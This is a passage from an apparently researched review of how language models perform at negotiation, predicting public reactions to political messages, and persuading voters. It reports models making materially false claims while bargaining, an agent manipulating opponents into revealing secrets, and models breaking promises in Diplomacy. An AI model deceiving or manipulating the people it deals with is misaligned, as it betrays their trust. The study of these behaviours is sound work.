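A model that beat the best human players at Diplomacy would still have shown only some of the skills a political strategist needs. A player who runs France has no voters to persuade and no parliament that can block a war, and the armies follow every order. No laws limit what players may do to one another, and no court enforces their bargains. The game's rules are complete and everyone knows them, whereas the finance minister may not learn whether a rebel motion is in order until someone rules on it. Every player also has the same goal, which is to control 18 supply centres, but the minister has to work out whether the rebel leader wants the farm subsidies, a better job or a good headline.

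## Can language models out-negotiate trained people?

Negotiation exercises, long used for teaching in business schools, require each side to work out what the other wants and would settle for, a skill that Diplomacy does not test. Each player gets private instructions listing the value of every possible term, so researchers can calculate exactly how well each side did. They can also have a trained person negotiate against a model, which the recent Diplomacy experiments did not do.

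### Walk-away value and surplus

A negotiator's walk-away value is the value of their best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). Suppose a seller wants at least 100 for a bicycle because a dealer has offered that much, and a buyer will pay up to 150 because a shop sells the same model at that price. The surplus, the total gain from a deal beyond both sides' walk-away values, is 50. At a price of 120, the buyer gains 30, or 60% of the surplus, and the seller gains 20.

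Haggling over the price only divides the surplus, which negotiation scholars call claiming value. Negotiators create value by finding terms that enlarge the surplus. If the seller can deliver the bicycle at a cost of 5 and delivery is worth 15 to the buyer, including it raises the surplus to 60. At a price of 130, the buyer gains 35 and the seller 25, each 5 more than before. But someone has to bring up delivery, and a buyer who admits to wanting it badly may end up paying a higher price. A negotiator can be good at creating value and bad at claiming it, or the reverse.

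### The exercises and the ratings

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested both skills with exercises adapted from MBA courses at an elite American business school. Two negotiators exchange messages in their own words for up to six rounds, and neither sees the other's payoffs or walk-away value. A formula converts the agreed terms into a payoff for each side. The paper first appeared in February 2026, and the latest version has a more modest title and softer claims.

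Two of the exercises, Main Street and Service Quote, concern only a price. In two others, SnyderMed and Hire Talent, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate the salary, bonus, start date, location and other terms of a job. In IP License, an inventor and a firm disagree about whether a regulator will approve an invention. If the firm puts the chance at 10% and the inventor at 50%, a bonus of 100, payable on approval, costs the firm 10 on average by its own estimate and is worth 50 to the inventor, so both should want a large bonus and a small payment up front. They can't both be right about the regulator, so some of the combined gain they expect isn't real.

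The last exercise, Site Purchase, has no acceptable deal because the buyer insists on complete freedom to change how the site is used, and the seller will sell only if the present use continues. Zhu and colleagues used it to screen models. Of the 232 that ran reliably, 83 failed to walk away at least once in six attempts. Only 20 of the remaining 149 completed six job negotiations with matching terms, no broken rules and a gain for both sides. The researchers dropped impractical models and near-duplicates and added some new releases, which left 13 models, so their results describe a select group.

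Chess ratings use only wins, draws and losses, but a negotiator who takes 90% of the surplus has done much better than one who takes 51%. The PieArena ratings therefore use the share itself:

share ~ Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ), where μ = 1/(1 + e^(−η)) and η = θ₁ − θ₂ + γx + φ

Here μ is the first negotiator's expected share of the surplus, and κ sets how tightly results cluster around it in a given exercise. The two θs are the negotiators' skill ratings, γx adjusts for who speaks first, and φ adjusts for any advantage the exercise gives the first negotiator's role. If the skills are equal and neither side has another advantage, η is 0 and each side can expect half. Among models without a scaffold, GPT-5 had the highest rating, at 0.22, and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 the lowest, at −0.36. The formula implies that GPT-5 would get about 64% of the surplus when negotiating with ERNIE if neither had another advantage.

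Roles can matter almost as much. In Service Quote, φ was 0.47, so if two negotiators were equally skilled, the one in the favoured role would get about 61.5% of the surplus.

The ratings also leave out failed negotiations. A model has a share to rate only if there is a deal, so its rating doesn't fall when talks collapse. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked fourth of the 13 models without a scaffold, although it failed to close 16% of its negotiations.

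### GPT-5 against business students

Zhu and colleagues then asked students at the end of a negotiation course to bargain with GPT-5 in a web chat. They analysed a sample of the completed deals, chosen to balance the comparison on factors such as who spoke first.

| | Main Street | Hire Talent |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Price of a small property | Seven terms of a job offer |
| Students' role | Always the seller | Half recruiters, half candidates |
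| GPT-5's scaffold | In half of the sessions | In every session |
| Sessions held, and deals reached | 89, 82 | 55, 51 |
| Deals analysed | 68 | 40 |
| GPT-5's average share | 60.3% | 46.2% |
| 95% confidence interval | 55.8% to 64.5% | 37.1% to 55.5% |

In the property negotiation, GPT-5 gained an average of about $121,000 of the $200,000 surplus, and the students gained about $79,000. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5 took 58.1% of the surplus without the scaffold and 62.4% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

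It is less certain that GPT-5 won because it negotiated better. GPT-5 was always the buyer, and the exercise may be easier for buyers. In Service Quote, also a negotiation over one price, the role advantage was large enough to produce a 60% share without any difference in skill. GPT-5's share should be compared with the share a trained student takes when buying from another trained student, but that share is unknown because no two students played this exercise against each other.

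The job negotiation is a fairer test because the students played both roles. They took 53.8% of the surplus, and the difference from GPT-5's share was not statistically significant. Forty sessions are too few to show that the two were equal, since the confidence interval includes a clear advantage for the students and a modest one for GPT-5. Zhu and colleagues interpret the result only as a lack of evidence for a medium or larger difference. The students had also just been coached to trade one issue against another, the skill this exercise rewards.

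Analysing only completed deals leaves out whatever GPT-5 lost by driving students away, but this can't have changed the property result much. Counting the seven failed sessions as zero for both sides would lower the averages to roughly $111,000 and $73,000. The incentives are a bigger concern, because students who completed a deal entered a $200 lottery however good the deal was. A student facing a stubborn opponent therefore had a reason to accept a poor price. Students also had reasons to try hard, including individual feedback and an assignment analysing their own performance.

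People may also bargain differently with a machine. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In experiments, people have refused unfair offers from a computer less often than the same offers from a person. If the students reacted similarly, they may have accepted demands from GPT-5 that they would have resented from a classmate. That would still be an advantage for anyone who sends an AI to negotiate, but it would not be evidence of skill.

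All the students came from one school, and fewer than half in each sample listed an MBA as their programme. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which professional negotiators did not significantly outperform students with some training. That makes the students a reasonable first standard, but a diplomat with 20 years of experience in trade talks might be a much harder opponent. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and its successors may do better.

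### Creating value, with and without a scaffold

Zhu and colleagues measured value creation by having pairs of students play SnyderMed and having each model play it against a copy of itself. The 23 student pairs achieved an average of 87.4% of the maximum surplus. Without a scaffold, GPT-5 reached 96.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 95.3% and Grok 4 94.3%, all significantly better than the students. Six of the 13 models did significantly worse than the students, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.0%. These figures probably overstate the models' ability, because two copies of one model may understand each other more easily than two strangers would.

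The scaffold adds two private steps before each message. The model first updates a summary of the offers so far, what the other side seems to value and the limits it has revealed, then sets a goal for the round and drafts a package to propose. With the scaffold, no model did significantly worse than the student pairs. Six of the 13 models improved significantly, but those that had already beaten the students gained little or nothing.

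This looks like strong evidence that a scaffold can make up for a weaker model, but the averages cover only the negotiations that ended in a valid deal. Each model played 20 times in each set-up, and some closed fewer deals with the scaffold. The last column below counts each failure as a surplus of zero, for the six models that improved:

| Model | Surplus in completed deals, without → with scaffold | Deals in 20 attempts | Surplus over all 20 attempts |
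|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% → 90% | 19 → 20 | 76% → 90% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 84% → 93% | 18 → 18 | 76% → 84% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 81% → 89% | 16 → 16 | 65% → 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% → 90% | 18 → 16 | 72% → 72% |
| Grok 3 | 85% → 96% | 19 → 15 | 81% → 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% → 86% | 20 → 12 | 75% → 52% |

Three of the six models still gain, but GPT-4.1 gains nothing and the other two lose. A negotiator that finds better deals but fails to close 40% of them is not an improvement, even though some of the failures may be clerical errors, because a deal counts only if both sides write down identical terms.

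The scaffold also made some models worse at arithmetic. When models negotiated several issues against other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly calculated the value of its own deal 80% of the time without the scaffold and 57% with it. The extra notes may have given it too much to track. Accurate arithmetic had no detectable connection with success, however. Grok 3 got the value of its own deal right only about 15% of the time, yet with the scaffold it had the highest rating in these negotiations. A rough sense of its preferences was apparently enough, although about 6% of its deals broke the rule that neither side should end up worse off than if it had walked away.

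### Does lying pay?

In the contests between models, Zhu and colleagues had another model compare each negotiator's messages with the facts in its instructions and count the materially false claims. Without scaffolds, Gemini 3 Pro made about 40 false claims per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 made 34, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 32, GPT-5 made 23 and Grok 4 made 11. Grok 4's negotiating results were about average, so a model could stay competitive without lying much.

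Most models made more false claims when only the price was at stake. OpenAI's o4-mini made 6 per 100 messages in the multi-issue exercises and 47 in Service Quote, which was only about price. A likely reason is that a haggler has little to offer except claims about costs, deadlines and rival quotes, which the other side can't check. Gemini 3 Pro made fewer false claims over price, with 24 per 100 messages compared with 48 in the multi-issue exercises.

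The researchers also had a model rate each negotiator's reputation, defined as how suitable it seemed for repeat business, based on qualities such as integrity and reliability. They compared lying and reputation with gains in 3,270 multi-issue deals, adjusting for which models were negotiating. A negotiator whose lie rate was one standard deviation (about 0.6 lies per message) above its opponent's took 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus. A negotiator whose reputation was one standard deviation better than its opponent's took 1.8 points less.

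These effects are small. In the bicycle sale, 1.9 points would be worth about 1. Lying may not have caused them, since the analysis only shows that lies and larger shares tend to occur together. The link with reputation is especially doubtful, because the judge read the whole negotiation and may have given negotiators low marks for bargaining hard rather than for lying. A bad reputation also has no later consequences in an exercise that happens once.

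### Warm and ruthless agents

An international competition at MIT in February 2025 gives a different impression of what hard bargaining achieves. *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, by Dylan Walsh, describes how participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, practised on the sale of a used lamp, and entered the agents in a tournament. In more than 180,000 negotiations, the agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job. The organisers, led by Michelle Vaccaro and Jared Curhan, scored the agents on value created, value claimed, efficiency and the impression they made on their opponents. The tournament mainly compared instructions, since participants did not build their own models.

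Agents told to be warm, meaning friendly and sympathetic, generally did better than cold or ruthless ones. Dominant agents, which pushed hard for their own interests, were good at claiming value but more often ended up without a deal. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) gives two examples. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and that only winning mattered. Other agents often walked away from it, so it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, then use what it had learned to claim as much value as it could. It did both well.

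The difference from PieArena, where a good reputation was associated with a smaller share, may come from how the two studies treat failed talks. For example, a tough agent that takes 60% of the surplus in each deal but reaches a deal only 70% of the time averages 42% over all negotiations. A friendly agent that takes 50% and reaches a deal 90% of the time averages 45%. The tough agent would therefore rank higher in a study that counted only completed deals, even though it gets less on average.

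The competition doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results. Participants wrote their own instructions, and those who thought to ask for warmth may have written better prompts in other ways. The final ranking also rewarded agents for leaving their opponents satisfied, which favours warm ones. Curhan adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

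Some of what worked was specific to AI. The overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions to prepare before each of its nearly 400 negotiations by analysing its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point. Textbooks give people the same advice, but few would follow it 400 times. Another agent was among the best at claiming value because it manipulated its opponents into revealing their private information, though it ranked in the bottom 12% for opponents' satisfaction. A person would probably have recognised the trick, so its success is weak evidence about negotiating with people. It does suggest that a government would be unwise to send an agent into talks without testing how well it keeps secrets.

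### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for the company's employees. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what prices. Each volunteer's agent then had $100 to spend, and it advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without asking the volunteer for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

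The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial, since the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

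People carried out the deals from only one version, and everyone in that version had Opus. The comparison between the two models therefore comes from deals that nobody carried out. This should not have affected the bargaining, because the agents followed the same procedure in every version, but nobody actually lost money because of the stronger model's advantage.

People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the sample is too small to show that people can't tell the models apart.

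Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had started with higher asking prices, and most of the gap disappeared once Anthropic adjusted for that. In the MIT competition, by contrast, the style of the instructions mattered a great deal. Anthropic's market was a small, friendly one among colleagues, and the company was testing its own product, so the result may not hold among strangers. Models did all the negotiating, so the market shows that one model can beat another but doesn't show whether a model can beat people.

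### What political bargaining adds

In all of these exercises except the employee market, each negotiator knows from the instructions what every outcome is worth. The finance minister has to estimate even the value of walking away, which is the larger of 6, for giving way, and 10p, for standing firm, where p is the chance that the rebel leader is bluffing. Suppose a compromise that keeps half of the cut is worth 8. If p is 0.7, the compromise is better than walking away, which is worth 7, but if p is 0.9, walking away is worth 9 and the minister should turn the compromise down. A model that negotiates very well could still give the minister bad advice if it misjudged p.

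Many political issues can't be priced. A rebel leader might accept a cut in farm subsidies in return for a cabinet post, a public apology or a delay until after the regional elections, but there is no formula for converting an apology into millions in subsidies. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their exercises leave out ambiguous preferences and coalitions of several parties.

The rebel leader also negotiates on behalf of the party's members of parliament, who may vote a deal down, and the rural voters who elected them, and a deal has to satisfy both groups. If there is a 30% chance that the party rejects the compromise and the government falls, the compromise is worth only 0.7 × 8, or 5.6, to the minister, who would do better to give way at once. A leader can also use the threat of rejection to bargain, by claiming, truthfully or not, that the party would never accept less. Representing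 even one person is hard. In the employee market, for example, an agent bought its owner the same model of snowboard that he already had.

In PieArena, a signed contract pays out automatically, but nobody can sue the junior party if it takes the budget compromise this year and threatens to bring down the government again next year. Each side therefore has to judge whether the other will keep its word, and the models that broke so many promises in Diplomacy may not be trusted for long. The two parties will also negotiate again over next year's budget, and if a minister lied to gain an extra 2% of the surplus, the rebels may no longer believe the government.

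When more than two parties negotiate, some can form alliances and exclude others. Researchers have tested models on this with scoreable games, in which six parties with secret scores negotiate over a building project. Another team repeated the tests in 2025 and found that in many of the games, a single model could produce a comparably good deal without any negotiation. A model may therefore score highly by guessing a compromise most parties would accept, even if it could not persuade them to agree to it.

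## Can language models predict how the public will react to messages and policies?

The rebel leader's threat depends on rural voters, so the finance minister needs to know how those voters would react to a cut in farm subsidies and whether the right message could win some of them over. Survey experiments can answer such questions, but they take weeks and cost money. A language model can predict the results in minutes, and researchers have compared many such predictions with real people's responses.

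The usual procedure imitates a randomized experiment. The researcher gives the model a profile, such as a 54-year-old woman who lives in a farming district and voted for the junior party, and asks how strongly she supports the cut on a scale from 0 to 100. The researcher also asks for an answer after a message, perhaps a promise that the savings will keep rural hospitals open. After doing this for hundreds of profiles that together resemble the population, the researcher calculates:

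Predicted treatment effect = average simulated answer with the message − average simulated answer without it

If the averages are 46 and 38, the model predicts that the message will raise support by 8 points.

### The largest test

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published the largest test of this method in *Nature* in 2026 as *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered the experiments by recording their plans in advance, which makes it harder to hide failures. GPT-4 then simulated how Americans would respond in each condition.

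The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. A correlation of 1 means that predictions and results lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The often-quoted figure of 0.85 comes from the 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. That version covered 476 effects and 105,165 participants, which is not quite the same data as in the Nature paper. The Nature paper's abstract describes the correlations as strong but gives no number.

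Memory of the results can't explain most of GPT-4's success, because its predictions still correlated strongly with the results of studies that had not been published or posted by its training cutoff. The working paper reports a correlation of 0.90 for these unpublished studies.

The working paper described GPT-4 as equal to or better than human forecasters. The Nature paper claims only that GPT-4 was about as accurate as the average of many people's forecasts. This is still impressive, given that political practitioners barely beat chance at predicting which messages would persuade people. The economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the Nature paper that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

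A high correlation across 70 experiments on different subjects may overstate how well a model would predict the results of a campaign's messages. Some experiments have large effects and others have almost none, and a forecaster who can tell these apart will score well even without being able to rank five messages on the same issue. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large experiments that each compare many interventions, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower than for the 70 experiments, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A campaign choosing among its own drafts would probably see accuracy closer to that in the megastudies.

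### What a high correlation can hide

GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley. This kind of error does not lower the correlation between predicted and real effects. Suppose a model predicts that three messages will raise support by 8, 4 and 2 points, and the true effects are 4, 2 and 1. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every prediction is double the true effect.

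A campaign that can afford only one of these messages will still choose correctly, because the order is right. It can also safely drop the weakest draft, or send the best two to a proper trial with voters. But other decisions depend on the size of the effect:

| Decision | What the campaign expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the best message can win a referendum that has 45% support | 53%, a win | 49%, a loss |
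| Whether to pay 100,000 to show it to 50,000 voters | 4,000 new supporters, at 25 each | 2,000 new supporters, at 50 each |
| How many people to recruit for a trial of the message | Enough to detect an 8-point effect | About a quarter of the number needed for a 4-point effect |

If canvassing costs 40 for each supporter it wins, the second error leads the campaign to buy advertising when it should have canvassed. The third error follows from the sample-size formula used for the trial of campaign advisers.

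Correlation is also unaffected when every prediction is off by the same amount. Predictions of 3, 1 and 0 points correlate perfectly with true effects of 1, −1 and −2, but the last two messages drive voters away, and neither was predicted to. For a campaign, mistaking a harmful message for a harmless one could be worse than overestimating a good one.

Campaigns also want to know which message to send to whom, but the evidence that models can predict this is weaker. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the 2024 working paper found low correlations for differences in effect between demographic groups. *The AI interviewer* describes a similar gap in psychology, where Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 experiments. It recovered 76% of the main effects (whether a treatment worked overall) but only 47% of the interactions (whether the effect depended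 on something else). A model may therefore correctly predict that the hospital message works, but not whether it works better on farmers than on pensioners.

People with bad intentions can also use a model's ability to rank messages. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's willingness to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model might refuse to write such posts but still help someone choose the most harmful existing ones.

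### Asking for the effect directly

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered for their studies and asked the models how large each effect would be, without having them simulate respondents. Most of the studies were randomized trials, but two examined policies already in force, bans on phones in schools and restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food stamps. Each model had no internet access and forecast only results that became public after its reported training cutoff.

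The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a simple rule that predicts the average effect in the other papers. When Vivalt fitted a line to the forecasts and results, the slope was 0.86 for Astra and 0.90 for Anthropic's Fable 5, both close to the slope of 1 that indicates forecasts of the right size. The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. For five of the six, the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%.

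This suggests that the exaggeration in GPT-4's simulations is not a permanent defect of language models. It isn't clear what removed it, because Vivalt used newer models, a different method and experiments on different subjects. The detailed plans also helped, since forecasts tended to be better for studies with longer descriptions. A campaign's first draft of a leaflet gives a model much less information than an economist's protocol does.

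Even a small error can matter in politics. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so Astra's median error would be about 2.7 points. An error of that size could easily put three messages in the wrong order if their true effects are 4, 2 and 1 points.

Direct forecasts worked well in a single earlier study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, found a correlation of 0.89 between GPT-4's forecasts and the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

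### Simulated polls

The minister also needs to know what voters think before they see any message. Silicon sampling is an attempt to estimate this without asking them, by using a language model to simulate survey respondents' answers. This is harder in one respect than predicting a message's effect, because an error that is the same with and without the message cancels out of the estimated effect but remains in a simulated poll.

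One of the most common errors is that simulated people agree with one another more than real people do. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared two ways of using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict answers to 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans. The study divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. In the first method, the model answered each question 20 times as a member of a group. In the second, it estimated in one reply what share of the group would choose each answer.

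The simulated individuals were far too uniform, and in many cases all 20 gave the same answer. A model posing as a member of a group tends to give that group's most likely answer every time, so if 60% of conservative women oppose a policy, the simulated women may all oppose it. This can also distort simulated experiments. A message that raises support from 40% to 45% may appear to have no effect, because "oppose" is still the most likely answer, while one that raises it from 49% to 51% may appear to convert everyone.

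Asking for the shares directly worked better in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. This method reproduced the spread of opinion fairly well, but its estimate of a group's average opinion was off by about 15% of the answer scale. On a yes-or-no question, that would be an error of 15 percentage points, which is often large enough to misidentify the majority view.

Asking models directly does not remove political bias either. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, compared daily predictions from nine model set-ups with five national polls of how voters rated the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. All nine overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability. The median prediction was about 60%, which was 10 to 15 points above the polls' average, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted more than 80%. The errors for Donald Trump were smaller, with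 predictions too high compared with some polls and too low compared with others.

The comparison is imperfect, since the models had to predict exit polls of people who voted, and some of the benchmark polls covered all adults. That difference could hardly explain an error of 20 or 30 points. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on much less text about Harris, who had only just become the candidate, than about Trump. If so, internet access should have helped, but models that had it were not consistently more accurate. Some models' predictions also barely changed in response to events, and GPT-4o's prediction for Trump stayed the same throughout the campaign.

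Those results came from 2024 models, but the results of newer tests are not much better. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report from September 2026, tested digital twins, which are simulated versions of individual survey participants. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. To a campaign using them, each group would look like a solid bloc with few people left to persuade.

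Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an obvious interest in the results, also tested digital twins, or simulated respondents. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, found that the twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, they were wrong by as much as 12.8 points. Increasing the number of twins from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Interviewing ten times as many people in a real random poll cuts sampling error by about two-thirds, but adding twins doesn't correct errors that come from the model.

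An accurate overall figure can also hide large subgroup errors that cancel out. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an earlier test in which the simulated totals for common political questions were within four points of the real survey, but the errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and could reach 30 for the smallest. An accurate total would therefore be little help to a minister worried about one group of rural voters.

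### Which groups do models misread?

Gong and colleagues also found that the error in predicted average opinion was about 5 points larger for conservatives than for moderates, on a 100-point scale. It was about 6.5 points larger for people who called themselves very conservative, and about 1 point larger for liberals.

Race made little difference in Gong and colleagues' study, which seems to conflict with Pew's finding about Black adults. But Gong and colleagues divided people only into white and non-white, so averaging Black Americans with Asian and Hispanic Americans could have hidden errors about Black Americans. They also asked models directly for a group's answers, whereas Pew simulated individuals.

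In the Nature study, by contrast, GPT-4 performed well across demographic groups, and where its performance differed, it did better on white and Republican samples. This doesn't necessarily contradict the surveys, because a model can misjudge a group's opinion and still predict how much a message will change it. If a model underestimated Republican support for a border policy by 10 points both before and after a message, its prediction of the message's effect would still be exactly right.

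### Predicting opinion outside the United States

Most of these tests use American surveys, and models are trained on a great deal of text about American politics. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, instead used a telephone survey conducted after Taiwan's 2024 elections. They gave three open-weight models each respondent's background and answers to 28 questions, and had the models predict the same person's answers to 14 others.

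The best model, Qwen3.5, predicted 52.1% of answers exactly. Always guessing the most popular answer would have scored 46.6%, and the models' prompt included data on how the population had answered each question. A random forest, a standard statistical method, scored 58.3% after training on about 960 of the respondents. Ku and colleagues emphasise that Qwen reached roughly 90% of the forest's accuracy without training on any respondents' answers, but its improvement over guessing the most popular answer was less than half of the forest's.

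Accuracy varied widely by subject. The table shows the average for the three models:

| Question | Language models | Trained random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Which party would best improve welfare | 67% | 66% |
| Whether the government handled COVID-19 well | 63% | 66% |
| Whether relations with China are improving | 59% | 71% |
| Economic outlook for next year | 44% | 52% |
| Like or dislike of a presidential candidate | 25% | 33% |
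| Position between independence and unification | 23% | 56% |

The models did best where party loyalty largely determines the answer. The last two questions use a 0-to-10 scale, which makes an exact match harder, so the 23% is not directly comparable with the 67%. But the forest scored 56% on the same scale, which shows that the respondents' other answers contained much more information about sovereignty than the models used.

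Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models hedge on such a sensitive subject. But two of the three models predicted positions that were more spread out than the real ones, whereas hedging by placing everyone near the middle would have made them less spread out. The models may have assumed that each party's supporters hold more extreme views on sovereignty than they do, which would fit Pew's finding about exaggerated group differences.

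The language of a model's training data may also matter. Qwen, which has strong Chinese training, beat Google's same-sized Gemma 3 by 4.5 percentage points, but a single comparison can't establish the reason. Results from one country also can't represent the rest of the world, though there are other signs of uneven coverage. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test in which GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of published field experiments with about 78% accuracy, but was less accurate on experiments outside the West and on those about gender.

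### Correcting the model with real answers

If a model's error is consistent, researchers can measure it on a small group of people and subtract it. One version of this is prediction-powered inference:

Corrected estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) among the people surveyed

Suppose a model predicts an average support of 60 for a policy among 10,000 voters, and a survey of 400 of them finds that the model overestimates support by 12 points on average. The corrected estimate is 48. The survey only has to measure the model's errors, so if those vary less from person to person than opinions do, the corrected estimate is more precise than one from the survey alone. If the model is poor, its predictions add little or no precision.

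van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, compare several such methods and work out when they improve precision. They also help researchers decide how to divide a budget between interviews and predictions. For a campaign, this is a more realistic use of the technology than replacing its polls, though it still has to pay for some interviews.

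Training on past experiments can help too. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. The strongest model's predictions matched people's answers 36% better in studies that were not in its training data. A government or large party with thousands of unpublished message tests could presumably do the same with its own data, and its rivals would not know how well it worked.

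### Reactions over time, at the ballot box and under attack

Most of the survey experiments in this research measure what people say shortly after reading something, but the minister needs to know what rural voters will think in six months, when the first subsidy payments fall. Vivalt's models forecast some economic outcomes that came later than that, but those outcomes were not opinions about a political message.

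People also don't always act on the opinions they express. A voter may tell a pollster that the cut is outrageous and then stay at home on election day. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* notes that the 2024 working paper found low correlations for field experiments, which measure behaviour in everyday settings. None of the tests described here compares predictions with individual votes or with turnout at a protest. Protest is probably especially hard to predict, as the example of the would-be protester in Cairo suggests.

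A survey experiment also usually shows people one message without a reply from opponents. In a real dispute, the rebels would respond to the hospital promise the same afternoon, perhaps with a list of hospitals the government has already closed. A model can simulate that exchange, but nobody knows whether the simulation is accurate without a matching experiment on people.

There is some evidence on whether language models can predict how people react after talking to one another. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026; not the PieArena team) used GPT-4o to simulate three foreign-policy experiments in which people decided alone, in groups of equals, or in groups with a leader and advisers. One experiment tested whether people judge a proposal more harshly when it comes from an adversary. The simulations reproduced the direction of the effect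 in all three experiments when people decided alone, and in five of the six group comparisons.

However, the three experiments test well-known biases, so anyone who had read a psychology textbook could have guessed the direction of most results. The original results were also published in 2022, before GPT-4o's training ended, so the model may have seen them. Discussion had not significantly weakened the biases in the human groups, so a model could do well without understanding how discussion affects them.

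Models also have trouble with new situations, which is when politicians most need a forecast. They did well on questions that pollsters ask every month, where a politician could look up the answer, and badly on a candidate who had just entered the race. A fair test would record a model's predictions on the day a government announces an unfamiliar policy, then survey the same people for several months while the opposition campaigns against it.

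## How good are language models at campaign work, policy advice and political forecasts?

Most of the strong evidence on language models in campaigns concerns persuading voters in conversation, which is one part of carrying out a campaign, not planning it. The best evidence on written advice comes from business and military planning, which are only partly like politics. Models have a clearer record at forecasting because their predictions can eventually be checked against events.

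### Arguing with voters

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with the videos that campaigns already use. Some Americans chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks later. In a second experiment, on three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

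Newer models did better in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models on 19,145 people. Chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video on the same policy. In the second of the study's two experiments, which tested four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion most, by 18.7 points, and Grok 4 least, by 11.8.

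The ranking of models depends on the prompt, as it did in Diplomacy. GPT-5 moved opinion by 20.4 points when the researchers told it only to persuade, and by 11.0 when they told it to rely on information. Claude did slightly better with the information prompt. The margins of error are wide, but a campaign that used one model's best prompt with another model could easily get poor results.

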